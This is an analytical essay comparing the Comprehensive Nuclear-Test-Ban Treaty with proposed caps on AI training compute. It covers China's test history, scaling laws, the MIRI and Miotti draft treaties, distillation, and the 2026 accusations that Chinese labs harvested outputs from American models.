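China used the time to carry out six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996. Gill and Medeiros calculate that at its average rate since 1964 it would have carried out about three. The test on 15 May 1995 had a yield of 85 to 110 kilotons and came four days after a conference of governments agreed to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Under that treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The same conference had urged the nuclear states to show the "utmost restraint". In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and it soon gave up its main objections to the draft test ban treaty.

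The speed of the programme suggests that Chinese scientists expected the ban to hurt them. According to Gill and Medeiros, people in the armed forces and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They wanted more tests because the other nuclear powers had already run far larger and more sophisticated programmes. They were particularly worried by American confidence that stewardship could replace testing. They feared that if the United States also built effective missile defences, China might no longer be able to make a credible threat of retaliation.

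Sha Zukang, who led the Chinese delegation, described the difference similarly twenty years later in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). He cited the test totals of China, France and Britain and called all three "junior" nuclear weapon countries, partly to argue that the United States and Russia should disarm first.

The Foreign Ministry nevertheless persuaded China's leaders to sign. Its officials argued that China's reputation as a responsible great power depended on it, and that the treaty would help create a peaceful environment for economic growth and encourage American and Russian disarmament. China was also under pressure from other countries over its tests. Japan suspended grants to China after the explosion of May 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about the test site near their borders. After France finished its test series in January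 1996, China was the only country still testing.

Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer who served with the delegation, gave a more favourable account of the decision. CISAC's summary, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, says China wanted a peaceful environment in which to modernise and already had an effective nuclear force for self-defence. It also connects the decision to China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A country that wants only to retaliate needs some warheads that will survive an attack and reach their targets, and it can tolerate an opponent with better designs.

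Even after the treaty's adoption, Sha regretted that it included no promise by nuclear states not to use their weapons first, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. He also objected to the rules for on-site inspections, which allowed governments to rely on their own intelligence as well as on the international monitoring network.

China may also have been less far behind than its scientists' protests implied. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen secret information about several American warheads, including the most advanced, the W-88. The Chinese government denied needing to steal anything and said its own scientists had learned to design neutron bombs and miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Neither side was neutral, but Gill and Medeiros point out that either account could help explain why China's leaders were willing to stop testing.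 If China already had a compact warhead design that it trusted, it had taken the most important step before the ban began and had less to gain from further tests.

### The argument that the ban held America back

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the idea that the freeze on testing favoured the United States. It holds that the United States froze its own weapons when it stopped testing, while China kept improving its arsenal, partly through covert tests. The claim that China made improvements lawfully and the claim that it cheated rest on different evidence.

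Chen's *China steps up pace in new nuclear arms race* reported figures from a major Chinese weapons research institute showing that China conducted an average of five experiments a month to simulate nuclear blasts, more than the United States. The leader is therefore not the only country with substitutes for testing. But the number of experiments does not show how accurate the resulting predictions are. China still has only 45 known explosions to check its codes against, and more laboratory experiments cannot increase that number.

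The American freeze was also partly voluntary. The United States stopped testing four years before the treaty opened for signature, and it interprets the treaty as still allowing it to design and modify warheads. Where it did not do so, the reason could be money or policy rather than the treaty. Holum told the senators in 1998 that there was no military requirement to test.

The allegation of cheating would be more damaging if true. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out explosive nuclear tests and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory; American officials had previously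 spoken of concerns. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that in 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke of preparations for a low-yield test at Lop Nor. A 2020 State Department report said that China had blocked the flow of data from its seismic sensors to the CTBTO.

DiNanno dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said that China had muffled it by decoupling, which usually means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. China denies the accusation. The CTBTO replied that its network had recorded two events that day, both far smaller than the nuclear explosions it can identify. This reply does not rule out the American claim, because a successfully muffled test would produce a signal that small, as would many things that are not nuclear tests. Small Wars Journal's *Testing "On An Equal Basis" or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026) nevertheless treats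 the reply as a denial.

Evidence from within the American government is mixed as well. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese armed forces, published less than two months before DiNanno's speech, does not mention Chinese nuclear testing, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out. The government may have withheld the information to protect its sources. But nobody outside the two governments can establish from the public evidence alone whether the test took place.

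If it did, that would count against the claim that the ban froze China's knowledge, because yields in the hundreds of tons are in the range that Cochran and Paine thought useful for checking boosted designs. But it would also suggest that Chinese designers still badly wanted data from explosions, since their government would have risked a serious scandal to obtain a small amount. That fits the first premise, that states with less test data are worse off without further testing.

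### Who would gain from a return to testing

In October 2025, more than three months before DiNanno's speech, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. According to Small Wars Journal, the administration can use the allegation against China to justify new American tests. The argument is that if China is testing secretly, restraint puts only the United States at a disadvantage.

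Critics reply that China and North Korea would gain most from renewed testing. Specialists whom Losey interviewed in 2025 pointed out that other countries would probably follow an American test with their own. If each state then carried out ten tests, the United States would add about 1 percent to its total, China would add 22 percent, and North Korea would more than double its record of six. These percentages exaggerate the difference, since the value of a test depends on what it measures, but they show why a state with few past tests might welcome an excuse to resume. Weitz likewise says in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that many American analysts have speculated about reasons for China to resume testing, including its small number of past tests.

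This argument could hold even if the allegation against China is true, because a general return to testing could help China more than the cheating did. A state that hides its tests has to keep them small. If the moratorium collapsed, China could openly carry out the multi-kiloton tests that the National Research Council thought it would need for new types of strategic weapon, which it would have great difficulty concealing now.

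The critics' case is weaker if the United States has a serious problem that only an explosion could solve, because a single test would then be worth a great deal, however many it had already conducted. Clinton's 1995 conditions allowed for this, but Holum said in 1998 that he did not expect to need the exemption, because the laboratories had been able to repair the faults they found.

Both sides assume that test data are valuable, but they disagree about whether the United States still needs more and how much its rivals would learn.

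### Better warheads and larger arsenals

The record supports the premise that the test ban preserved the leaders' advantage in warhead knowledge. States that had tested more kept a wider range of proven designs and better means of checking repairs and modifications. The scientists who lost the debate in Beijing expected this to matter, and so did Holum. But their predictions don't show how large the advantage has remained, and outsiders can't measure it because governments keep the accuracy of their simulation codes secret.

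The test ban did not preserve an advantage in the number of weapons. Sha told Heilmann that the nuclear powers had planned for the test ban to curtail improvements in quality and for a second treaty, ending the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, to limit numbers. Governments never concluded the second treaty. By the estimate in the Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999), China already had enough material for more than 2,000 weapons, far more than it had built, so it could have greatly expanded its arsenal even if production had stopped immediately.

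China has since used some of that room. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find that China has greatly expanded its nuclear modernisation over the past decade, with more weapons and more types of weapon. A state can put a warhead design it tested before 1996 on a new missile or submarine without a nuclear explosion, provided the warhead can withstand the journey. The state can answer most of the remaining questions through flight tests and ordinary engineering.

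Such changes can matter more than a better warhead. A country might have 100 warheads on missiles in fixed silos, and its opponent might be able to destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. If the country builds 200 more of the same design and puts them on mobile launchers, only half of which the opponent can find, it can retaliate with 110 warheads instead of 10. The opponent's warheads may still produce more energy for their weight, but that lead no longer protects it from retaliation.

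It is also hard to say how much of the remaining advantage is due to the treaty. Holum told the Senate in 1998 that the United States had no plans to resume testing. If the United States would have kept to this without a treaty while China continued to test twice a year, the ban stopped only the country that was catching up, and preserved a good deal of the American advantage. If both countries would have continued testing, American designers would have learned more too, and the gap in warhead knowledge might be wider today.

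## Where the cap falls, and the models trained before it

The second premise is that a compute cap would let the leader keep using its pre-cap models and data. How much this helps the leader depends on where the cap is set. The test ban's limit is zero for everyone, whereas a compute cap can be above or below the size of the training runs each side has already done.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, is closer to a compute cap in this respect. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries had carried out many larger tests in the 1960s. They kept what they had learned and went on testing smaller devices.

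### Three places to set the limit

Suppose the leader's largest past training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the trailing power's used 5 × 10^24, a hundredth as much. Under a cap, each side can use its old model or train a new one up to the cap. The largest run behind any model a side may lawfully use is therefore the larger of R, the size of its largest past run, and C, the cap. The table applies this rule to three caps, assuming both sides have had time to train up to the cap.

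| Cap | Leader's largest run | Trailing power's largest run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (above both past runs) | 10^27, new | 10^27, new | 1 |
| 5 × 10^25 (between them) | 5 × 10^26, old | 5 × 10^25, new | 10 |
| 10^24 (below both) | 5 × 10^26, old | 5 × 10^24, old | 100 |

Under the cap of 10^27, the leader can double its largest run, while the trailing power can multiply its own by 200. The ratio between their largest runs could rise to 200 for a while if the leader trains its new model first, but after that only the trailing power could train larger models than it already has. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the trailing power would need a little over three years to reach 10^27. It would also need enough chips for a run that would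 take a hundred thousand H100s, running at half speed, almost eight months. Export controls could therefore hold it well below the limit.

With the cap at 5 × 10^25, the trailing power can multiply its largest run by ten but can never match the computation used to train the leader's old model. The leader can't train another model with that much computation either, but it still has the old one. The leader's developers would have little reason to train a new general-purpose model with a tenth of the computation unless their methods had improved a great deal.

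A cap of 10^24 would leave both sides with models they could not legally train again. A new model trained at the cap would use a fifth of the computation that went into the trailing power's old model and a five-hundredth of what went into the leader's. For these two sides, the result resembles the test ban. But a third country that has never trained a large model could still train one up to 10^24, whereas the test ban forbids a newcomer even its first explosion.

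When the cap falls between the two powers' past runs, raising it tenfold cuts the leader's ratio by a factor of ten. Once the cap is below the trailing power's past run, lowering it further doesn't change the ratio. A leader that cared only about its relative position would want a cap no higher than its rival's largest run, while the rival would want one above the leader's. People who want a cap because they fear what larger models might do also prefer a low one. Even a strict cap proposed entirely for safety would preserve the leader's advantage in computation better than a loose one, so a trailing power could not tell from the number alone whether the motive was safety or advantage.

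### From compute to error

A model trained with a hundred times the computation is not a hundred times better. One way to translate the ratios is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it has processed. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

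Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of text fragments it processes in training. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms, which shrink as N and D grow, make up the reducible loss.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β), and the best D in proportion to compute raised to the power α/(α + β). At the best N and D, both reducible terms in the formula are proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.155 with the original values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285.

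Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss to 70 percent of its original value, and a hundred times cuts it to 49 percent. In the example, the leader's reducible loss starts at about half the trailing power's and stays there under the cap of 10^24. Under the cap of 5 × 10^25, the trailing power improves until the leader's reducible loss is 70 percent of the trailing power's. Under the cap of 10^27, their reducible losses become equal.

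Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had errors because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their values give a power of −0.178, which hardly changes the comparison. A tenfold increase in compute leaves 66 percent of the reducible loss, and a hundredfold increase leaves 44 percent.

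The choice between total and reducible loss matters more. By the corrected fit, the total loss would be about 1.92 for the trailing power's old model and 1.86 for the leader's. The totals are close because the irreducible loss, E, makes up 1.82 of each. Halving the reducible loss therefore lowers the total by only about 3 percent, and the formula can't convert either reduction into skill at a particular job.

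This scaling law is also old, and serves here only as an illustration. The largest run behind it used at most roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of the compute in the leader's run in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs in the same data and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the ratio between the larger and smaller runs' compute grew, and the largest ratio it tested was much smaller than ten thousand.

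Developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law, because a small model is cheaper to run. Under a cap, the extra text would use up permitted operations. A developer at the limit could get a more capable model by training a larger one on less text, but each answer would then cost more.

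Models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of a broad set of exam questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. A side with better methods could therefore keep a lead even under a cap that left both sides with equal compute.

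### How MIRI's draft agreement treats old models

The most detailed proposal, a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would set a very low cap. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades.

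The United States and China would lead the coalition and would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and maintain the detailed rules. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Size of the run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
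| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Since any training of a pre-agreement model counts as further training, a developer cannot continue such a model's pretraining up to 10^24.

Sixteen H100s could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the monitored range begins well below the scale of commercial development. A developer planning such a run would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

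The leader would lose some of its advantage in methods under these rules. An American developer that wanted to use a secret technique in a monitored run would have to get it onto the approved list and let a Chinese inspector check the code. The draft includes protections for secrets, such as forbidding inspectors to remove data from the site, but an inspector can still remember an idea. The developer could avoid the problem by running its old models and training nothing new above 10^22.

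The technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objected.

#### Why old models stay in use

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so anyone can download and run those models. The draft's commentary concludes that governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but could prevent large modifications, because those require many chips. That is why there is a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

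The argument is sound for models with published weights, but these contribute little to a lead, because the trailing power can download them too. The leader's advantage lies in models whose weights its developers keep private. A government could order a company to stop running such a model, and under the draft, inspectors would already be monitoring the data centres. The case for leaving private models in use therefore has to rest on the draft's other reasons. These are that existing systems are safe enough to run, that people should keep the benefits of services such as ChatGPT, and that permission to keep using AI chips is expected to persuade countries to join.

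Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the 1991 START treaty as precedents for setting a limit below what the parties already have. The naval treaty required governments to scrap dozens of large warships, and START required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The draft AI agreement does not require anyone to retire existing models, so a model trained with 500 times the permitted computation can remain in service indefinitely.

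The limit on further training is the same for both sides, but it is larger relative to the trailing power's old model. In the worked example, the limit of 10^23 FLOP is 2 percent of the computation used to train that model and 0.02 percent of the computation used to train the leader's. How much either side could gain depends on the method, since some kinds of post-training achieve a lot with little computation. The limit applies to each run, and the draft does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer might therefore try to improve an old model in several stages, though inspectors could block any stage above 10^22 FLOP.

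#### The ban on research

Limiting training compute alone would not stop progress, because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after three years with one twenty-seventh of the original compute. If the trend continued long enough, people could train dangerous models on consumer computers, and governments would have to monitor those computers as well.

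The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, which inspectors would find harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and could place auditors in selected organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor a large share of them.

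The premise about old models depends on the research restrictions nearly as much as on the cap. Better methods are the main way a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could overtake an old one trained with far more. The restrictions are meant to prevent superintelligence, but if they worked, they would also make the leader's models become outdated more slowly. The test ban, by contrast, does not restrict theoretical research on nuclear weapons.

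The head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately for thirty days if delay would endanger security, but both the United States and China would have to agree to a longer change. If better methods emerged despite the restrictions, the technical body would have reason to lower the cap, perhaps to 10^23. That would leave the compute ratio between the two sides' old models unchanged, but a country that had relied on training new models would lose ground to both sides.

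This fits awkwardly with the paper's statement that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. The cap of 10^24 lies below the largest known runs on both sides, so the leader would keep its advantage in models it had already trained. The paper does not elaborate, but the statement makes sense if "lead" means the ability to stay ahead in new development. American developers could no longer use their greater supply of chips to train larger models than their rivals, and any new model they trained above 10^22 would need Chinese approval.

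### Proposals that treat old models differently

The draft treaty that Andrea Miotti co-wrote also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and it regulates those between 10^21 and 10^24. But it would prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, with no exception for existing systems. The leader in the example would have to give up its 5 × 10^26 FLOP model, and the trailing power its 5 × 10^24 FLOP model. Both would be left with models of 10^24 FLOP, and the compute ratio would fall from 100:1 to 1:1 on the day they complied.

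So two treaties with the same cap can have opposite effects on the leader's advantage. The second premise holds under MIRI's draft, which allows the use of old models, but fails under Miotti's, which forbids it.

A ban on possession would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can watch workers break up a battleship, but a model's weights are a file, and a developer that deletes one copy while they watch may have another. Running the model for many users takes a lot of chips and might attract attention, but storing a copy on a few disks in a safe would not. If the leader cheated and the trailing power complied, the leader would have a secret model trained with 500 times as much compute as anything its rival could use. A trailing power might reasonably prefer the MIRI rule, because it would know that the leader still has its old models, and it could keep its own too.

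Anthony Aguirre's proposal gives a much higher example limit, 10^27. That is twice the leader's past run in the worked example, so it would allow the trailing power to catch up in computation. The limit is somewhat tighter than it looks, because his count includes the computation used to train any model from which the new one is distilled. If the trailing power distilled a model from one of the leader's that had used 5 × 10^26, half of the new model's allowance would be gone before its own training began.

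The higher limit offers less safety by MIRI's standards, because it allows larger models than any that Epoch AI knows of.

### The largest American and Chinese runs

As of September 2026, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The leader's figure in the worked example comes from this estimate.

The best-documented Chinese figures are smaller and older. Scher and colleagues, using Epoch's data from July 2025, give about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1. The American figure is 125 times the larger of these. This ratio compares two published estimates and doesn't measure the present gap, because Chinese developers may have completed much larger runs since then.

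The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the developers of several models have disclosed too little for a direct estimate of training compute. To find large Chinese models, it searched two leaderboards for models that scored above others known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. This search can miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed poorly, and a score alone does not show how much compute the developer used. Epoch AI also counts only publicly announced models, so it leaves out any that a government or company has trained in secret.

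The American figure may also be out of date. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold over the following year, as the earlier trend suggests, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026, even if no one outside the developer could estimate it. A cap of 10^27 would then fall between the two sides' largest past runs instead of above both, and the trailing power could reduce the ratio between them to 2.5 but no further.

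How much this uncertainty matters depends on the cap. A limit of 10^24 is below even the DeepSeek figures from 2025, so it would still be below both sides' largest runs if either had larger undisclosed ones. The effect of a 5 × 10^25 limit depends more on the Chinese figure. If a Chinese developer has already completed a run of that size, the cap would leave China no room to catch up by using more compute. Negotiators would therefore have reason to ask about each other's largest past runs and to be careful in answering.

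These compute figures also greatly overstate the leader's advantage in ability. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, although Grok 4 had used more than 150 times as much compute. They say much the same of gpt-oss-120B, an American model with published weights that used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers can make up for some of a compute shortage with better methods or distillation, so these examples do not show that compute had stopped mattering.

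### Training before the deadline

Under MIRI's draft, a model counts as old if its developer created it before the agreement took effect. Both sides would have an incentive to finish their largest runs before then, just as China hurried to finish its nuclear tests while diplomats negotiated the test ban. If the largest runs in the example grew fivefold a year during two years of talks, the leader's would reach 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP and the trailing power's 1.25 × 10^26. The ratio between them would still be 100, but both sides would enter the agreement with much more capable models. If only the leader had enough chips to speed up, the ratio would also grow.

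MIRI's proposed timetable partly addresses this problem. Before any ban took effect, the United States and China would notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they use and what they can do. Each side could then see a last-minute rush by the other, but neither would yet be obliged to stop.

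## Data and distillation: an advantage that can leak

The second premise covers the leader's data as well as its models. A compute cap doesn't require a developer to delete anything, so a leader would keep its records of past training runs, its users' conversations, its collections of training tasks and any text written by its strong models. Each of these might be as useful to the leader as test data is to a nuclear state. They differ in what a developer can learn from them and in how easily a rival can get them.

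### Records of past training runs

Developers use these records much as physicists use data from old nuclear tests. The developers fit a scaling law to the model size, amount of training text and loss of each past run, then use it to predict the result of a new run before they start it.

Variety matters in training runs, as it does in nuclear tests. Developers often train on about 20 fragments of text per weight to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a developer always does this, model size and the amount of text rise together, so it can't tell how much each contributed. To find out, it needs some runs with an unusual ratio of text to weights.

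Under a cap, the leader could make full use of its records from past training runs. If it has trained models both smaller and larger than a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it can choose the settings for a new run at that limit by interpolation. Interpolation is also safer than extrapolation when using data from old nuclear tests.

But a rival can replace much of what it lacks. The test ban forbids even small nuclear explosions, whereas a compute cap would let a developer do hundreds of training runs below the limit and fit its own scaling law. The developer could not get results from above the cap, but those matter mostly to someone planning a breakout. Old records would be more valuable under MIRI's draft agreement, because it would also restrict research into better training methods.

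Developers keep most of their records private, but some become public. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple published the law they fitted. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and detailed information about the training. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* credits this release with opening up a new way of training models to reason step by step, four months after the American company OpenAI introduced it. Theft is another route. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

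### Conversations with users

Conversations with a model show its developer what users want and where the model fails. If a programmer asks for a piece of code, rejects the first version and accepts the third, the developer has a bad and a good answer to a real problem. The developer could include such examples in a capped training run, and they would take little compute.

Unlike nuclear test data, this asset would keep growing after the limit took effect. The United States has had no new measurements from nuclear explosions since 1992, but a leader that still ran its pre-cap models for customers would collect new conversations every day. The trailing power's developers would also collect them from their own customers, some of them abroad. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 have been making inroads in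 the United States.

A rival has no direct access to the leader's logs, but other people may have copies of the conversations in them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, claims that some Chinese laboratories have bought transcripts of other people's conversations with American models.

### Training tasks

For reinforcement learning, developers also collect problems whose answers they can check, such as a faulty program with tests that the repaired version must pass. Collecting these problems uses none of the permitted compute, but the model's attempts to solve them and the training that follows both use some.

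A model learns from a task only if it sometimes fails at it. Once the model succeeds every time, the developer needs harder tasks. A collection of tasks can therefore lose its value within a few rounds of training, while the record of a nuclear test stays useful for as long as the warhead is in service.

A rival can pay experts to write its own training tasks. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that China has plenty of experts who could supply training data as good as what Western firms sell. According to the post, Chinese laboratories probably prefer to get data from models because it is far cheaper and nearly as good. Strong models can also write tasks and grade the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

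### How distillation works

Distillation trains a model on text written by strong models. A model trained before the cap can keep producing new text for this purpose, because it can answer new questions for as long as the rules allow inference. The nuclear equivalent would be a test ban that let a country keep exploding one old warhead to take new measurements.

Distillation usually goes like this:

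1. The developer collects questions or passages of text.
2. The teacher writes an answer to each question, or gives a probability for every fragment that might come next in each passage.
3. If the teacher wrote answers, the developer discards the bad ones.
4. The developer trains the student to reproduce the answers or the probabilities.

Probabilities carry more information than finished text. For a passage that begins "She poured the milk into the", a teacher might give "glass" 50 percent, "bowl" 30 percent, "cup" 15 percent and everything else 5 percent. An ordinary training text contains only one continuation, perhaps "bowl", and the training program treats it as the only right answer. A student would have to process many similar sentences to learn the proportions, but the teacher supplies them at once. The student's loss on one fragment is

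−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for fragment a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible fragments. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the fragment that really came next and 0 for all others.

Researchers do not agree on why distillation works. Busbridge and colleagues mention several explanations, including that it makes the training signal less noisy and that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers are informative.

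A customer usually receives only the text a model produces. The leader's own developers can also use the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, so their old model is more useful to them for training a new one than it is to a rival who buys access.

The student can be better than its own training compute would allow because its developer does not have to repeat the computation that went into the teacher. By the scaling law as Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it, an ordinary model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.96, and the leader's pre-cap model, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.86. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP on the probabilities from the leader's model might have a loss between the two, even though its training obeys the cap.

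### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether the student gains depends on its size, the amount of training and the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues tested this with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion fragments of English text. In one set of experiments, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes at fixed levels of student compute. In another, they kept the students the same and varied how the teachers' compute was split between model size and training text. They also paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. They fitted a formula to the results that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent, even for models stronger than those used in the fit.

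The teacher's size and the amount of its training text affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher helped up to a point, after which the student got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher well. The leader's largest model might therefore be a poor teacher for a small student, and the benefit of training the teacher with 500 times the compute would not fully carry over to the student. Some students did better than their teachers, so the teacher's level is not a strict ceiling.

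Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute or text, and that amount was higher for larger student models.

Distillation made sense when the teacher already existed or had other uses. If a developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, it always got a lower loss by spending the total compute for both models on training the student without a teacher.

A cap makes this condition much more important. The leader already has its teacher. A country that had never trained a strong model, and couldn't get access to anyone else's, would have to train its teacher under the cap, so that teacher would be no better than any other capped model. A pre-cap model resembles a nuclear test record in that it improves later work and a latecomer cannot lawfully reproduce it.

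However, the experiments were small. No run can have used more than about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the lowest cap discussed here. The formula also predicts loss on ordinary text rather than skill at a job. Earlier results with larger models are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite several model families that did better with distillation, including Google's Gemma, and one study that found distillation did worse.

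### Whether the teacher's compute counts

Whoever writes a cap has to decide how much of this computation counts. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a developer trains a student with 50 billion weights on 2 trillion fragments of text. At six operations per weight and fragment, training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit. The teacher has a trillion weights and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Calculating its probabilities takes about two operations per weight and fragment, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole text, which is over the limit.

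| What counts toward the limit | Total FLOP | Allowed under 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| The student's training and the teacher's probabilities | 4.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | About 5 × 10^26 | No |
| All three | About 5 × 10^26 | No |

Busbridge and colleagues compare the same four ways of counting, though their purpose is to advise developers on how to spend compute. If the cap counted the compute used to produce the teacher's probabilities, this developer could still comply by cutting the text to 400 billion fragments. If it counted the compute used to train the teacher, as Anthony Aguirre proposes, the developer could not legally train a student of any size from this teacher. The leader could still run its old model but could not use it to improve a new one.

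Aguirre's rule would remove an important benefit of owning a pre-cap model, but inspectors would find it hard to apply. Text has no reliable mark showing which model wrote it, and the public internet contains a great deal of model-written text, so a developer could break the rule by accident. The rule would also encourage the leader to have its best model write as much text as possible before the cap took effect, in the hope that the text would later count as ordinary data.

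### The accusations of 2026

A trailing developer that can query the leader's model also has a strong teacher, without having to train it. The finding that favours a leader with a pre-cap model therefore also favours a follower with access to that model. Openly released weights help a follower even more, because anyone who downloads them can get the model's output probabilities as well as its text.

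American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have been doing this on a large scale. The suspicion goes back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers observed people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

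On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two senators that Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026).

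The US government repeated the accusation in April and gave details on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of text fragments since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

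Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

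Evidence like this could identify a company, but the logs belong to Anthropic, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. It argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips too.

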